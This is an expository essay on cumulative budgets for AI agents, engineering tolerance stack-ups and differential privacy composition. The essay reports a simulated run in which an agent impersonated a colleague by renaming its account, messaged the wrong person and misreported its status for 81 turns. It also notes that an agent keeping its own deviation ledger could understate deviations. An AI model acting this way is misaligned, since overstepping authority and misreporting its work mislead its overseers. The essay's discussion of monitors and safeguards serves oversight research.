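# Cumulative budgets for deviation, side effects and resources in multi-step execution

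## Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

A cumulative budget caps the sum of some quantity over a whole course of action, while a per-step limit caps each action regardless of what came before it. A speed limit works like a per-step limit, while the weekly cap on a lorry driver's hours at the wheel is a cumulative budget. Such budgets are used in otherwise unrelated fields. Radiation protection caps the dose a worker may receive over a year, software teams cap the time a service may be down, and spacecraft designers divide a fixed mass among the vehicle's parts. Some researchers now want to apply cumulative budgets to AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as searching, editing files or sending messages over dozens or hundreds of steps. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), one such proposal, contrasts the usual rules, which allow or deny each action, with a reserve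 that shrinks as the agent acts.

If no step may exceed an amount L, then N steps can add up to as much as N × L. A limit on each step may be enough when N is small and known in advance, but the number of steps an agent will take is often unknown. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The possible total then quadruples, even though every step stays within its limit.

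One remedy is to lower L until N × L is no more than the desired total. For a total of 100 units over 50 steps, that means a limit of two units per step. But this forbids an acceptable plan in which one step takes 30 units and the other 49 take almost nothing. A cumulative budget of 100 allows that plan and still stops 50 steps of three units each.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which part of the problem was the total number of turns spent waiting. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague over the company chat where some code was kept, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting. A check on single actions could have blocked the renaming, which was outside the agent's authority. But each turn of waiting for a reply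 is reasonable on its own, so only a count across turns would show that waiting had taken up most of the run's 98 actions.

### Small chances of failure, repeated

Risk accumulates too, though it does not add up as simply as turns do. Suppose that a safeguard, say a filter that inspects what an agent is about to do, fails on 5% of rounds. It holds in any one round with probability 0.95. If the rounds are independent, it holds through all of 14 rounds with probability 0.95^14, about 0.49, and so the chance of at least one failure is

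1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%.

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) use this sum to argue that a defence's being "95% effective" on one task is a poor guide to how it will perform over a long unattended run. They add that every safeguard of this type that they know of erases its record of risk when a task ends. More reliable components only postpone the problem. Wang and colleagues calculate that with 99% reliability per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps.

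The 51% figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures in different rounds are independent. If the safeguard has a blind spot for 5% of jobs, failing in every round of those and never in any others, its failure rate per round is still 5%, but the chance of at least one failure in a 14-round job is also only 5%. If instead no job ever has more than one failure, the chance rises to 14 × 5% = 70%. This is the maximum under the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances for each round. The average number of failures per job is 0.7 in all three cases, because averages add up whether or not the rounds are independent.

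Part of the argument still holds under a weaker assumption. Wu and colleagues show that if every round carries at least a 5% chance of failure, whatever happened before it, and the run never halts early, then the chance of failure over fourteen rounds is at least 51%. The proof needs only the chain rule of probability. Given survival so far, the chance of surviving the next round is at most 0.95, and fourteen such factors multiply to at most 0.49. The bound does not apply to the blind-spot case because one clean round there proves that the job is safe, and the chance of failure drops to zero.

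It is doubtful that real agents meet that assumption. Wu and colleagues ran 485 simulated attacks at each of several lengths against an agent whose safeguards reset with every task. The attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time over five rounds and 6.2% of the time over both ten and twenty. Extrapolating from the five-round figure with the independence formula gives 5.7% at ten rounds, which is close to the observed rate, and 11.1% at twenty, which is nearly double it. Wu and colleagues note that the plateau does not imply a constant chance of failure per round.

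The gap is wider on ordinary work. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to twenty dependent jobs in simulated web services. GPT-5.5, the top scorer on the longest chains, passed 94.9% of single jobs. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of twenty-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that failures cluster, because a model that handles the early part of a simulated service tends to handle the later part too. The second is that the grading is lenient. A chain passes if the final result and the earlier steps it depends on are right, so an agent can get other steps wrong and still pass. The second explanation matters for a budget because a count of departures from the plan would include mistakes that the final grade ignores.

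Dependence between steps can also make later failures more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may reflect harder tasks. Wang and colleagues give more weight to an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who planted wrong answers in a model's record of its own earlier work and found that its later accuracy fell.

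Recovery matters as much as the error rate. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, an agent makes an error with probability 3% at each step, and an uncorrected error turns into irreversible failure with probability 5% at each later step. If the agent never corrects anything, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it corrects a standing error with probability 25% per step, the chance is about 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the error rate per step is not enough to predict how a run will go, and why somebody has to keep a record of the run as it happens.

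### What a budget consists of

Recording a total does not limit it, and a cap needs several further decisions before it can work. A family of four might share a phone contract with 20 gigabytes of mobile data a month and set their phones to ask permission before any download larger than 200 megabytes. This per-step limit would still allow 150 downloads of 150 megabytes each, or 22.5 gigabytes in total. The contract's monthly allowance applies to the total, and the contract has every part that a cumulative budget needs.

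| Part | What it settles | In the family's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | What counts, and in what measure | Mobile data, in gigabytes |
| Addition rule | How the amounts of single steps make a total | Plain sum |
| Ledger | The running record of charges and of what remains | The operator's meter |
| Account holder | The person, team, agent or task that bears the charges | The family, across all four phones |
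| Reserve | The part held back for what nobody foresaw | 2 gigabytes that the parents leave out when they divide up the rest |
| Exhaustion rule | What must happen when the budget, or a stated share of it, runs out | A warning at 80%, a very slow connection at 100% |
| Renewal window | The period after which the budget refills | One month |

An action's charge is the amount it takes out of the budget. For example, a film that uses 1.5 gigabytes adds a charge of 1.5 gigabytes to the ledger.

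Gigabytes are easy to total because everyone agrees on what one is and they can simply be added. An agent's conduct has no such obvious unit. The run in the simulated software company lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent changed only two things outside itself. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues regard those two changes as what mattered. A budget in minutes would have counted almost entirely waiting, while a budget in outside changes would have counted none of that waiting. Whoever sets the budget also has to decide how to combine the amounts, since fourteen chances of 5% come to 70% by plain sum and 51% by the formula for independent rounds.

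How easily someone can get round a cap depends on who holds the account. If the family's phone contract gave each phone its own five gigabytes, a son who had used his up could borrow his sister's phone. An agent that can start other agents can get round its budget in much the same way, unless they all draw on a common one. Because the family's 20-gigabyte allowance renews each month, they can also use 40 gigabytes in six days without breaking the contract, 20 in the last three days of March and 20 in the first three days of April. A budget that refills limits the total in each window, but the long-run total can still grow with the number of windows, so a refill is hard to justify for harm that cannot be undone.

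A running total becomes a cap only when there is a rule for what happens once the budget is exhausted. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives a precise rule for AI agents. Before each step, the method compares an estimate of the step's risk with the remaining budget. If the step would use up the remainder exactly, it may go ahead, and the run then stops. If it would exceed the remainder, the method rejects it and has the agent look for another. Few developers seem to use even crude versions of this rule. Among 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), three had built timeouts for agents that overran their expected time or budget, whereas 14 had built checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly. The sample is too small to show how common either practice is.

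### Proposers, critics and executors

Time, money and data are quantities that an agent uses up, but deviation has to be measured against a plan. An agent that plans and acts in a single process may never write its plan down. Eric Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* describes an arrangement that routinely produces a written plan.

In an open agency, people state a goal as a prompt, and generative models respond with a variety of plans, most of which are discarded. Other models compare and criticise the plans and help select one. Task-oriented agents then carry it out in small increments, while independent monitors follow the results and prompt revisions of the plan. An executor is a system that carries out a plan someone else has approved. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that equally capable models, however large, could fill any of them. He has in mind jobs such as building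 a factory or developing a drug, though he thinks the pattern also applies to booking a trip. He contrasts it with a "unitary agent", which sets its own course and whose plans may be opaque to everyone else. In an open agency, the plan has to take a form that the next component can act on, and an observer can compare the executor's actions with it.

Drexler mentions budgets in *The Open Agency Model* when comparing how the two designs deal with power seeking. Open-ended goals, he writes, may give an agent a motive for secret plans to gain power, whereas in an agency, "Bounded tasks include time and budget constraints." In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources", and his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives operational units tasks "with defined scopes and budgets". But *The Open Agency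 Model* does not explain how large a task's budget should be, who tracks spending, or what happens when the money or time runs out. The constraints it names also apply to resources, so an executor could finish early and under budget after doing something quite different from what the critics approved.

One reader of the essay asked what would stop a designer from putting time and budget constraints on a unitary agent too. Apparently nothing would, and to that extent budgets are no special advantage of the open agency. Dividing the roles may still help with bookkeeping, because an agent that records its own deviations and decides how much each counts against the budget can understate them, while an independent monitor would keep the ledger outside the executor. This extends Drexler's proposal, which does not assign the ledger to anyone. The same reader warned that a system made of well-behaved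 components can still drift as a whole, just as steps that each stay within a limit can add up to a large deviation. Another reader wondered how the model would cope with tasks that consist of handling resources, such as dividing a company's budget among its projects. In such tasks, a cap on what the executor consumes would do very little to limit the sums it directs.

Suppose a company approves a 40-step plan for an AI executor to move its customer records to a new system. The executor reformats a field, skips a record that looks like a duplicate and changes the order of two transfers. A reviewer who saw any one of these departures alone might well allow it, but the company also needs to know how many it can accept before the migration is no longer the one it approved.

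## Adding up tolerances in a mechanical assembly

Mechanical engineers face a simpler version of that company's question. No workshop can make a part to exactly the size on the drawing, so the designer gives each dimension a target value and a tolerance, the largest acceptable error in either direction. A tolerance is a per-step limit, but the errors combine when workers assemble the parts, so the designer has to know in advance how large the combined error, called the tolerance stack-up, can become.

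Suppose ten steel plates, each meant to be 20 mm thick, have to fit side by side into a slot exactly 200.5 mm long. Each plate may be up to 0.10 mm too thick or too thin. Plates of exactly the right thickness would make a row of 200 mm and leave a gap of 0.5 mm. If the row is more than 0.5 mm too long, it will not fit, and if it is more than 0.5 mm too short, the plates will rattle. The ten plates therefore have a cumulative budget of ±0.5 mm.

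Engineers call the dimensions that determine the gap a chain, and they write the result as a weighted sum:

A = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

Here A is the dimension that matters, each X is the size of one part, and each weight a is how much A changes when that part grows by one unit. If A is the length of the row, every weight is 1. If A is the gap, every plate has weight −1, because a thicker plate narrows the gap. *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995), a review written at Boeing, notes that a weighted sum usually works for more complicated shapes too, if the errors are small.

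### The worst case and the root-sum-square

The cautious addition rule supposes that every part is at its limit and that all the errors push the same way. With T for the tolerance of each part, the total is

T(worst case) = |a₁|T₁ + |a₂|T₂ + … + |aₙ|Tₙ

For the ten plates this comes to ±1.00 mm, twice the budget. The rule needs no assumption about how the errors arise or whether they are related. Scholz points out that if the worst-case total is within the requirement and every part has passed inspection, every assembly is mathematically certain to fit.

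But ten plates that are all 0.10 mm too thick will hardly ever meet in one slot unless somebody picks them out on purpose. Usually some are thick and some thin, and the errors partly cancel. To see by how much, take two plates with errors e₁ and e₂. The square of their combined error is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

If each error averages zero, and one plate's error has nothing to do with the other's, the product e₁e₂ also averages zero. The average squares then simply add. The average squared error is the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation, σ. Designers commonly set the tolerance at three standard deviations, which takes in 99.73% of parts if the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Adding the variances and multiplying σ by three gives the root-sum-square rule:

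T(root-sum-square) = √(a₁²T₁² + a₂²T₂² + … + aₙ²Tₙ²)

For the ten plates, the root-sum-square is √(10 × 0.10²), or about ±0.32 mm. On these assumptions, only about two rows in a million would miss the ±0.5 mm budget. Scholz compares the two rules to two routes between opposite corners of a box. The worst-case sum is the route along the edges, and the root-sum-square is the diagonal. With equal tolerances, the worst case grows in proportion to the number of parts, n, while the root-sum-square grows with √n.

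The smaller total is valid only if the errors are independent, each centres on the target, and the machines are stable, so that next month's plates scatter as this month's do. The shape of the scatter matters less, because the sum of many independent errors of similar size is close to normal whatever the shape of each. The result is still approximate, and Scholz warns that a calculated 99.73% may actually be 98%. He considers independence probably the most essential assumption, and doubts that it holds when several parts of one assembly come from the same machine or expand in the same heat.

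### Errors in the same direction

Now suppose a slightly wrong machine setting makes the plates 0.05 mm too thick on average, with a scatter of ±0.05 mm. Nearly all of them are between 0 and 0.10 mm too thick, which is within tolerance, so they pass inspection. The ten offsets are all in the same direction, so they add directly to 0.50 mm. The scatter is still random and adds by root-sum-square to 0.16 mm, for a total of 0.66 mm. The average row is now exactly as long as the slot, so about half the rows will jam.

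Such offsets can come from tool wear or from a deliberate choice. Machinists may aim for the thick side because they can grind down a thick plate but have to scrap a thin one. As a result, an assembly can fall outside its limits even when every part is within its own, which *Inertial tolerancing and capability indices in an assembly production* (2010) identifies as the drawback of statistical tolerancing.

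Parts that vary less can still produce more failed assemblies if their average is off target. Manufacturers often rate a supplier by Cpk, the distance from the average part to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. Plates that centre on the target and scatter by ±0.10 mm have a Cpk of 1. Plates that average 0.05 mm too thick but scatter by only ±0.04 mm have a better Cpk of 1.25, yet half the rows jam. Parlar and Wesolowsky, in *Specification Limits, Capability Indices, and Process Centering in Assembly Manufacture*, warn that suppliers may reduce the yield of good assemblies by raising their own Cpk.

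A weaker correlation between the errors also widens the tolerance of the total, and the effect grows with the number of plates. If the errors of every pair of plates have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the plates come from the same batch of steel, the variance of the total for n plates rises by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × 0.1. The tolerance grows from ±0.32 to ±0.44 mm for ten plates, and from ±1.0 to ±3.3 mm for a hundred. AI agents that run on the same model could also have correlated errors, because they too share a source.

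### Corrections used in practice

The simplest correction multiplies the root-sum-square total by a fixed factor. Bender proposed a factor of 1.5 in 1962. According to Scholz, he chose it because machine operators asked what tolerance they can hold usually name about two thirds of the true spread. The factor raises the total for the ten plates to ±0.47 mm. That is just inside the budget, so a designer who relied on it would have approved the plates that jam half the time. The factor is too large for very short chains. For two plates it gives ±0.21 mm, which exceeds the worst case of ±0.20 mm.

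Greenwood and Chase, writing in 1987, called such factors a Band-Aid. A larger scatter still cancels from part to part, whereas an offset is the same in every assembly. Their own model, which builds on work by Mansoor from 1963, treats the two separately. The designer decides what share of each tolerance, η, the average part may be off by. The offsets then add by plain sum and the remaining scatter by root-sum-square:

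T = η × T(worst case) + (1 − η) × T(root-sum-square)

This becomes the root-sum-square rule when η = 0 and the worst case when η = 1. The badly set machine corresponds to η = 0.5, which gives the 0.66 mm found above.

Adding the offsets by plain sum is pessimistic if the machines miss their targets independently, some high and some low. Scholz therefore proposed adding the offsets by root-sum-square too, then adding the result to the total for the scatter. If each average may be off by up to a fifth of the tolerance, and any offset in that range is equally likely, the total is 1.346 times the plain root-sum-square. But he cautions that the meaning of the probabilities depends on the source of the error, because the scatter is new in every assembly, while the offsets stay fixed once someone has set up the machines. If the offsets happen to combine badly, most or all of the assemblies may fail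 until somebody resets the machines.

| Addition rule | 10 plates | 100 plates |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | ±1.00 mm | ±10.00 mm |
| Root-sum-square | ±0.32 mm | ±1.00 mm |
| Bender's factor of 1.5 | ±0.47 mm | ±1.50 mm |
| Greenwood and Chase, offsets up to 0.02 mm | ±0.45 mm | ±2.80 mm |
| Greenwood and Chase, offsets up to 0.05 mm | ±0.66 mm | ±5.50 mm |
| Scholz, independent offsets up to 0.02 mm | ±0.43 mm | ±1.35 mm |

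Bender's factor and a small shared offset give nearly the same total for ten plates, but the offset gives a much larger total for a hundred, because its contribution grows in proportion to n while Bender's total is a fixed multiple of √n.

A designer can also estimate the total error by Monte Carlo simulation instead of a formula. A computer draws a random error for each part, adds the errors up and repeats this many thousands of times, and the designer reads off the range that contains, say, 99.73% of the totals. Diet, Couellan and colleagues, in *A Chernov bound for robust tolerance design and application*, did this for a misaligned frame in an Airbus aircraft, using 200,000 draws. Airbus has no measurements at the design stage, so the simulation assumed that every error within a part's tolerance was equally likely. The simulated range agreed to within 1% with an Airbus rule of thumb, which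 multiplies the root-sum-square total by a factor that depends on how much larger the largest tolerance is than the others. But Airbus had derived that rule from simulations, so the agreement is not much evidence about real aircraft.

The Airbus chain also shows that small errors count for much less under the root-sum-square rule than under the worst-case rule. Its ten tolerances, in scaled units, run from ±1 down to ±0.09. Diet and colleagues give ±2.85 as the worst case and ±1.23 as the root-sum-square. The five smallest tolerances account for 0.67 of the worst case but add only about 0.04 to the root-sum-square, because squaring shrinks small numbers relative to large ones. If a budget totaled deviations by root-sum-square, minor ones would therefore add almost nothing as long as there was one big one.

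A simulation shows a shared bias only if someone puts one in. Diet and colleagues drew errors that were independent and centred on the target. PTC's *Types of Tolerance Stackup Analyses*, the documentation for a commercial tool, states that all the tool's statistical analyses also assume that the average part is at the midpoint of the tolerance range.

Published comparisons of predicted with measured assemblies seem to be rare. Scholz mentions that more assemblies failed in practice than the root-sum-square rule predicted, but he gives no figures. *A statistical approach for tolerancing from design stage to measurements analysis* (2020), by Diet and other members of the Airbus group, describes how to make the comparison. The method is to measure both the parts and the finished assemblies, then subtract the average error due to the parts from the assemblies' average error. The remainder is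 an offset that the design model missed, caused for instance by gravity acting on the parts during assembly. In an example with made-up data, the parts contribute an average error of +0.6 but the finished assembly is on target, so the offset must be −0.6. Measuring only the assembly would not have revealed this offset, and correcting the parts without removing it would have pushed the assembly off target.

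### The price of certainty

How accurately the workshop has to cut depends on the rule. To guarantee the ±0.5 mm budget in the worst case, each of the ten plates must be within ±0.05 mm. By root-sum-square, ±0.16 mm is enough. Tighter tolerances require slower cutting and more passes, which adds cost. If this added cost is inversely proportional to the tolerance, as one common model assumes, it is about three times as high under the worst-case rule as under root-sum-square. For a hundred plates, it would be ten times as high.

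Inspection costs partly offset this. The worst-case guarantee holds only if someone checks every plate, but a simple pass/fail gauge is enough. Statistical design needs only samples, but someone has to measure them properly and keep showing that the process is stable and centred. Atkinson, Miller and Scholz (2009), in a patent filed by Boeing, allow the looser tolerances only if Cpk is at least 1 and averages stay within a set percentage of the tolerance range. The second condition is in effect a separate limit on bias. Whitney (2004), in lecture notes on mechanical assembly, likewise treats offset and scatter as different errors that need different remedies. He advises correcting the offset first, but accepts that the opposite order also makes sense.

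The consequences of a bad assembly and how often the work will be repeated also matter. According to Wevolver's 2026 guide to tolerance stack-up, designers normally reserve worst-case analysis for chains of three or four parts, safety-critical interfaces, low-volume builds and cases where even one bad assembly is unacceptable. A factory that makes a million cheap assemblies can discard the few that jam and still save money. An AI executor that carries out an approved plan once is more like a low-volume build. There is no long production record to show whether its errors are independent, and even one failed migration of customer records may be unacceptable.

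### What can cancel and what cannot

Root-sum-square addition works because the errors can be positive or negative. The slot constrains only the sum of the plate thicknesses, so a thick plate makes up for a thin one. Radiation doses are never negative, so a worker who receives 3 millisieverts on one job and 4 on the next has received 7. The root-sum-square of 3 and 4 is 5, which undercounts the dose by 2 millisieverts. Other quantities that only grow, such as money spent and damage done, also need a plain sum, because every addition moves the total in the same direction, like the offset of the badly set machine. Privacy losses also only grow, but they have their own addition rules.

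Forecasts of such a quantity can still be wrong in either direction. If each of ten jobs should cost €500, give or take €100, the expected total is €5,000. If the errors are independent, overruns and underruns will partly cancel, so a planner can combine the uncertainties by root-sum-square, which gives about €316 rather than €1,000. The expected costs themselves still have to be added directly.

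Departures from a plan may or may not cancel out, depending on what the ledger measures. If one step of the migration finishes an hour late and the next an hour early, the migration is still on schedule. If the executor deletes one customer's record by mistake and enters another customer twice, the number of records is still right, but the company has lost one customer's data and may bill the other twice.

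## Privacy budgets: adding losses when each step depends on the last

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about any one person in it. Every published figure uses up part of a budget. Root-sum-square addition works for steel plates only if their errors are independent, but an analyst who queries a database usually chooses each question after seeing the last answer, and an AI executor chooses its steps in much the same way. The addition rules for privacy allow for such choices, though some of the rules fail if the analyst can also decide along the way when to stop.

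### What epsilon measures

Suppose a hospital keeps its records private but tells researchers how many patients meet any criteria they name. A researcher asks how many patients have HIV, and then how many patients other than the mayor have it. If the counts are exact, the difference between them reveals the mayor's status. The hospital can hide the difference by adding random noise to each count.

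To measure how well the noise hides one person, take two databases, x and x′, that differ only in that person's record, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the answer. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define M as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The loss parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much likelier an answer can be with one database than with the other. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for rare cases in which the loss exceeds ε. Suppose δ is zero, and someone who knows every other record thinks it 50% likely that the mayor has HIV. An answer can raise that to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1, and 99.995% with ε = 10.

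The hospital can achieve ε = 0.1 for a count by adding random noise that shifts the answer up or down by ten patients on average. But a limit of 0.1 on each answer gives little protection by itself. A researcher who asks the same question 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and will typically be off by only about one patient. The hospital therefore also has to limit the total ε across all answers.

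### From single answers to a total

The simplest way to combine privacy losses is to add them, which is called basic composition. If each of k queries has a privacy loss of ε, the total loss is at most kε, so 100 queries with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 10. Like the worst-case rule for the plates, this assumes that every answer reveals as much as it can about the same person.

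In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the advanced composition theorem, which gives a lower total in exchange for a small extra chance, δ̂, that the loss exceeds it:

ε(total) = ε√(2k ln(1/δ̂)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 queries at 0.1 each and a slack δ̂ of 10⁻⁵, the first term is 4.80 and the second 1.05, for a total of 5.85. Neither this total nor the simple sum of 10 is a strong guarantee. Ignoring the slack, a loss of 5.85 could still raise a suspicion from 50% to 99.7%.

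The saving is possible because the loss from a particular answer can be negative. Rogers and colleagues define the loss as the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under one database and its probability under the other. If the mayor has HIV, the noise may still push a count down and make it look as though he does not, which gives a negative loss. For a query with ε = 0.1, each answer's loss is between −0.1 and +0.1. Over many answers the positive and negative losses partly cancel, so the first term grows only with √k. But the answers slightly favour the truth, so the average loss is slightly above zero. This excess adds up in proportion to k, and the second term covers it.

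The formula gives a lower total than the plain sum only when there are many queries and each has a small ε. For up to 28 queries at ε = 0.1, the plain sum is lower. For 100 queries at ε = 1, the formula gives 220, more than twice the plain sum of 100. Both rules are valid, so the hospital can use whichever total is smaller.

A researcher who gets a suggestive first answer can aim the other 99 questions at the mayor, so the losses are not independent. The theorem still holds because the hospital draws fresh noise for each answer, and the limit of 0.1 applies whatever the earlier answers were. Given those answers, the expected value of the next loss is at most a small known amount, and the loss's deviations from its expected value average zero. The proof that repeated safeguards fail at least 51% of the time over 14 rounds also relied on a bound that holds whatever happened before.

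The total δ is the sum of the δs of the individual queries, as in the union bound. A query's δ can be, for example, the chance that a faulty procedure publishes someone's whole record.

A later method, Rényi accounting, changes the unit so that the plain sum itself gives a fairly tight total. For each query it records the Rényi divergence between P and Q, the distributions of the answer under the two databases:

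D(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) × ln E[(P(Y)/Q(Y))^(λ−1)], with Y drawn from P

The order λ sets how heavily large losses count. In a common variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy, a single number ρ caps the divergence at ρλ for every λ. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, give the conversions. A query with a given ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2, which is 0.005 for ε = 0.1. A hundred such queries add up to ρ = 0.5. Converting back just once, at the end, gives

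ε(total) = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 0.5 + 4.80 = 5.30

### Filters and odometers

Basic and advanced composition, in their original form, let the analyst choose each question as she goes, but she has to fix the number of questions and the ε of each before she starts. Few analysts work that way. Whitehouse and colleagues give the example of an analyst who learns from her results that she needs only one more computation and would like to use the rest of her budget to make it accurate. Another may be learning little and want to spread the rest of her budget over more questions.

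Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter has a total budget set in advance and checks the ε and δ of each query before the query runs. If the query would push the total loss over the budget, the filter halts the analysis. A privacy odometer has no preset budget. After each query it reports an upper limit on the loss so far, and with probability 1 − δ all of its readings are correct.

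With the plain sum, both tools are easy to build, and the analyst's freedom does not raise the limit on the loss. The sum limits the loss for every possible series of answers, so it does not matter when she stops. But Rogers and colleagues show that putting the εs she actually used into the advanced theorem's formula can understate the loss, because she can choose to stop when the answers happen to have revealed unusually much.

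Choosing when to stop also helps gamblers. Someone who bets on three tosses of a fair coin has a 50% chance of finishing ahead. If he can leave as soon as he is ahead, that chance rises to 62.5%. The advanced composition theorem limits the chance of an excessive loss after a fixed number of queries. An odometer's bound has to hold after every query, so an analyst who can stop at will has many chances to find a point where the loss exceeds it.

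Rogers and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable by constructing an adversary who keeps a running total of the loss and stops once it passes a threshold. For a database of n records, the adversary succeeds often enough to rule out any odometer that matches the advanced theorem in all cases. The necessary penalty is at most a factor of about √(ln ln n), which is 1.6 for a million records, and it disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n.

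A filter avoids the penalty because it has to rule out only one event, the loss exceeding the full preset total. An odometer's early readings are lower than that total, so the loss can exceed them more easily.

The table compares the rules for two sets of queries, with a slack of 10⁻⁵ throughout. The figures for filters are the smallest preset totals that allow all the queries.

| Addition rule | 100 queries at 0.1 | 10,000 queries at 0.01 |
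|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 100 |
| Advanced theorem, everything fixed in advance | 5.85 | 5.80 |
| Rogers and colleagues, filter | 7.98 | 7.96 |
| Rogers and colleagues, odometer for a million records | 10.45 | 10.43 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, filter | 5.30 | 5.30 |

Whitehouse and colleagues describe the constants in the 2016 formulas as too large to be practical. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool for checking differential privacy while a program runs, calls them only slightly worse than those of the advanced theorem. The difference here is about 36% for the filter. The odometer does worse than the plain sum on 100 queries but far better on 10,000 smaller ones.

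The newer filter gives the analyst the freedom to choose as she goes at almost no cost. It keeps a running sum of ε² and lets the next query run only if

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½Σε²

stays within the preset total, with that query included. For a preset total of 5.30, Σε² can reach about 1. After 50 queries at 0.1, an analyst has used 0.50. She then sees something interesting and asks one much more accurate question at ε = 0.7, which takes another 0.49. She can afford one last query at 0.1, but a query at 0.2 would bring the sum to 1.03, and the filter would halt. Under the plain sum, the accurate question would have cost as much as seven ordinary ones. Here it costs as much as 49, because squaring makes large charges count for more.

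Whitehouse and colleagues also built tighter odometers. Some match the advanced composition theorem at one moment chosen in advance, and others come close to it at every moment. Running several filters with different caps at once also produces an odometer. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) notes that this makes the reading less exact, since the number of filters is finite.

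Several analysts who query the same database can pool their answers, so separate budgets would understate what they learn together. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) extends filters to simultaneous interactive analyses that share one budget, even if their number isn't known in advance.

All these rules depend on knowing a query's maximum charge before it runs. The hospital knows this maximum because it chooses how much noise to add. Nobody adds calibrated noise to the steps of an AI executor, so someone would have to estimate how far each step could depart from the plan. If those estimates are too low, the real total can exceed the cap even if the filter halts when it should.

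### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the detailed 2020 figures that states use to redraw voting districts. A Bureau committee set the budget and raised it twice between the early trials and the final release.

| Release | Persons | Housing units | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of trial data, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Trial data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
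| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The first increase was partly planned. According to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), the Bureau deliberately favoured privacy in its early trials and had always expected the final budget to be much larger. It reported that with a budget of 12.2, the noise changed a county's population by five people on average, while ordinary census errors left an uncertainty of about 960. For a single block, the average change was three people and the uncertainty was six. The April settings also met all of the Bureau's accuracy targets for redistricting.

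The committee nevertheless raised the budget again on 8 June, after users of the trial data complained. The Census Bureau (2021) listed their concerns, including worse figures for tribal areas, errors that differed between diverse and homogeneous places, and inaccurate counts for small towns. Most of the increase went to total population and to race and ethnicity, for block groups and larger areas. The Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect counts in every block, which it said would make a working protection system impossible.

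The second increase, from 12.2 to 19.61, was larger than it looks because ε is an exponent. It raised e^ε, the limit on the ratio of probabilities, by a factor of about 1,650, to some 330 million. A limit that high rules out very little. But the limit covers an attacker who exploits every noisy figure at once, so a high value does not show that the published tables expose people. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concluded only that the protection achieved at such values is "harder to know". It also found that the new system had delayed releases, reduced the available data and impaired the quality of some of it.

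The budget of 19.61 covers only the redistricting data, so any further tables from the same responses need their own budgets. It also doesn't cover the state totals that determine seats in Congress, which the Bureau published without noise.

### Apple's daily refill

Apple has used differential privacy to collect statistics from its customers' devices, such as which emoji they use. The device adds noise before it sends a report, and the budget refills every day. Tang and colleagues examined the software's configuration and report files for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They found that the permitted daily loss was at least 29 higher in a test version of iOS 11 than in iOS 10.1.1. For emoji, the loss per record had risen from 1 to 2, and the maximum number of records in a report from one to ten. Adding the losses from each record, the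 permitted loss per emoji report rose from 1 to 20.

A daily limit of 29 permits a total loss of 870 over a 30-day month. The advanced theorem does not lower this total, because it helps only when each loss is small. Resetting the budget daily may be defensible for facts that change from day to day, since each day's reports concern something new. But someone who uses the same emoji every day reveals the same habit each time, and Apple could average out the noise across reports as the researcher did with the hospital's counts.

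Tang and colleagues applauded Apple for adopting differential privacy and for its other safeguards, but they objected to its secrecy. Apple could raise the loss per record, raise the daily rate or add a new category with its own budget, and its customers would not know. The researchers asked Apple to publish its algorithms and to let users see and adjust the rate.

### Guidance, and a ban on noise

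*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out advice from NIST, the US federal standards agency, on judging differential privacy systems. NIST explained that a lack of standards makes it hard to assess vendors' claims, such as that nobody could re-identify a person in the data. The guidelines arrange the questions a buyer should ask in a pyramid and describe common mistakes in implementing the mathematics in software.

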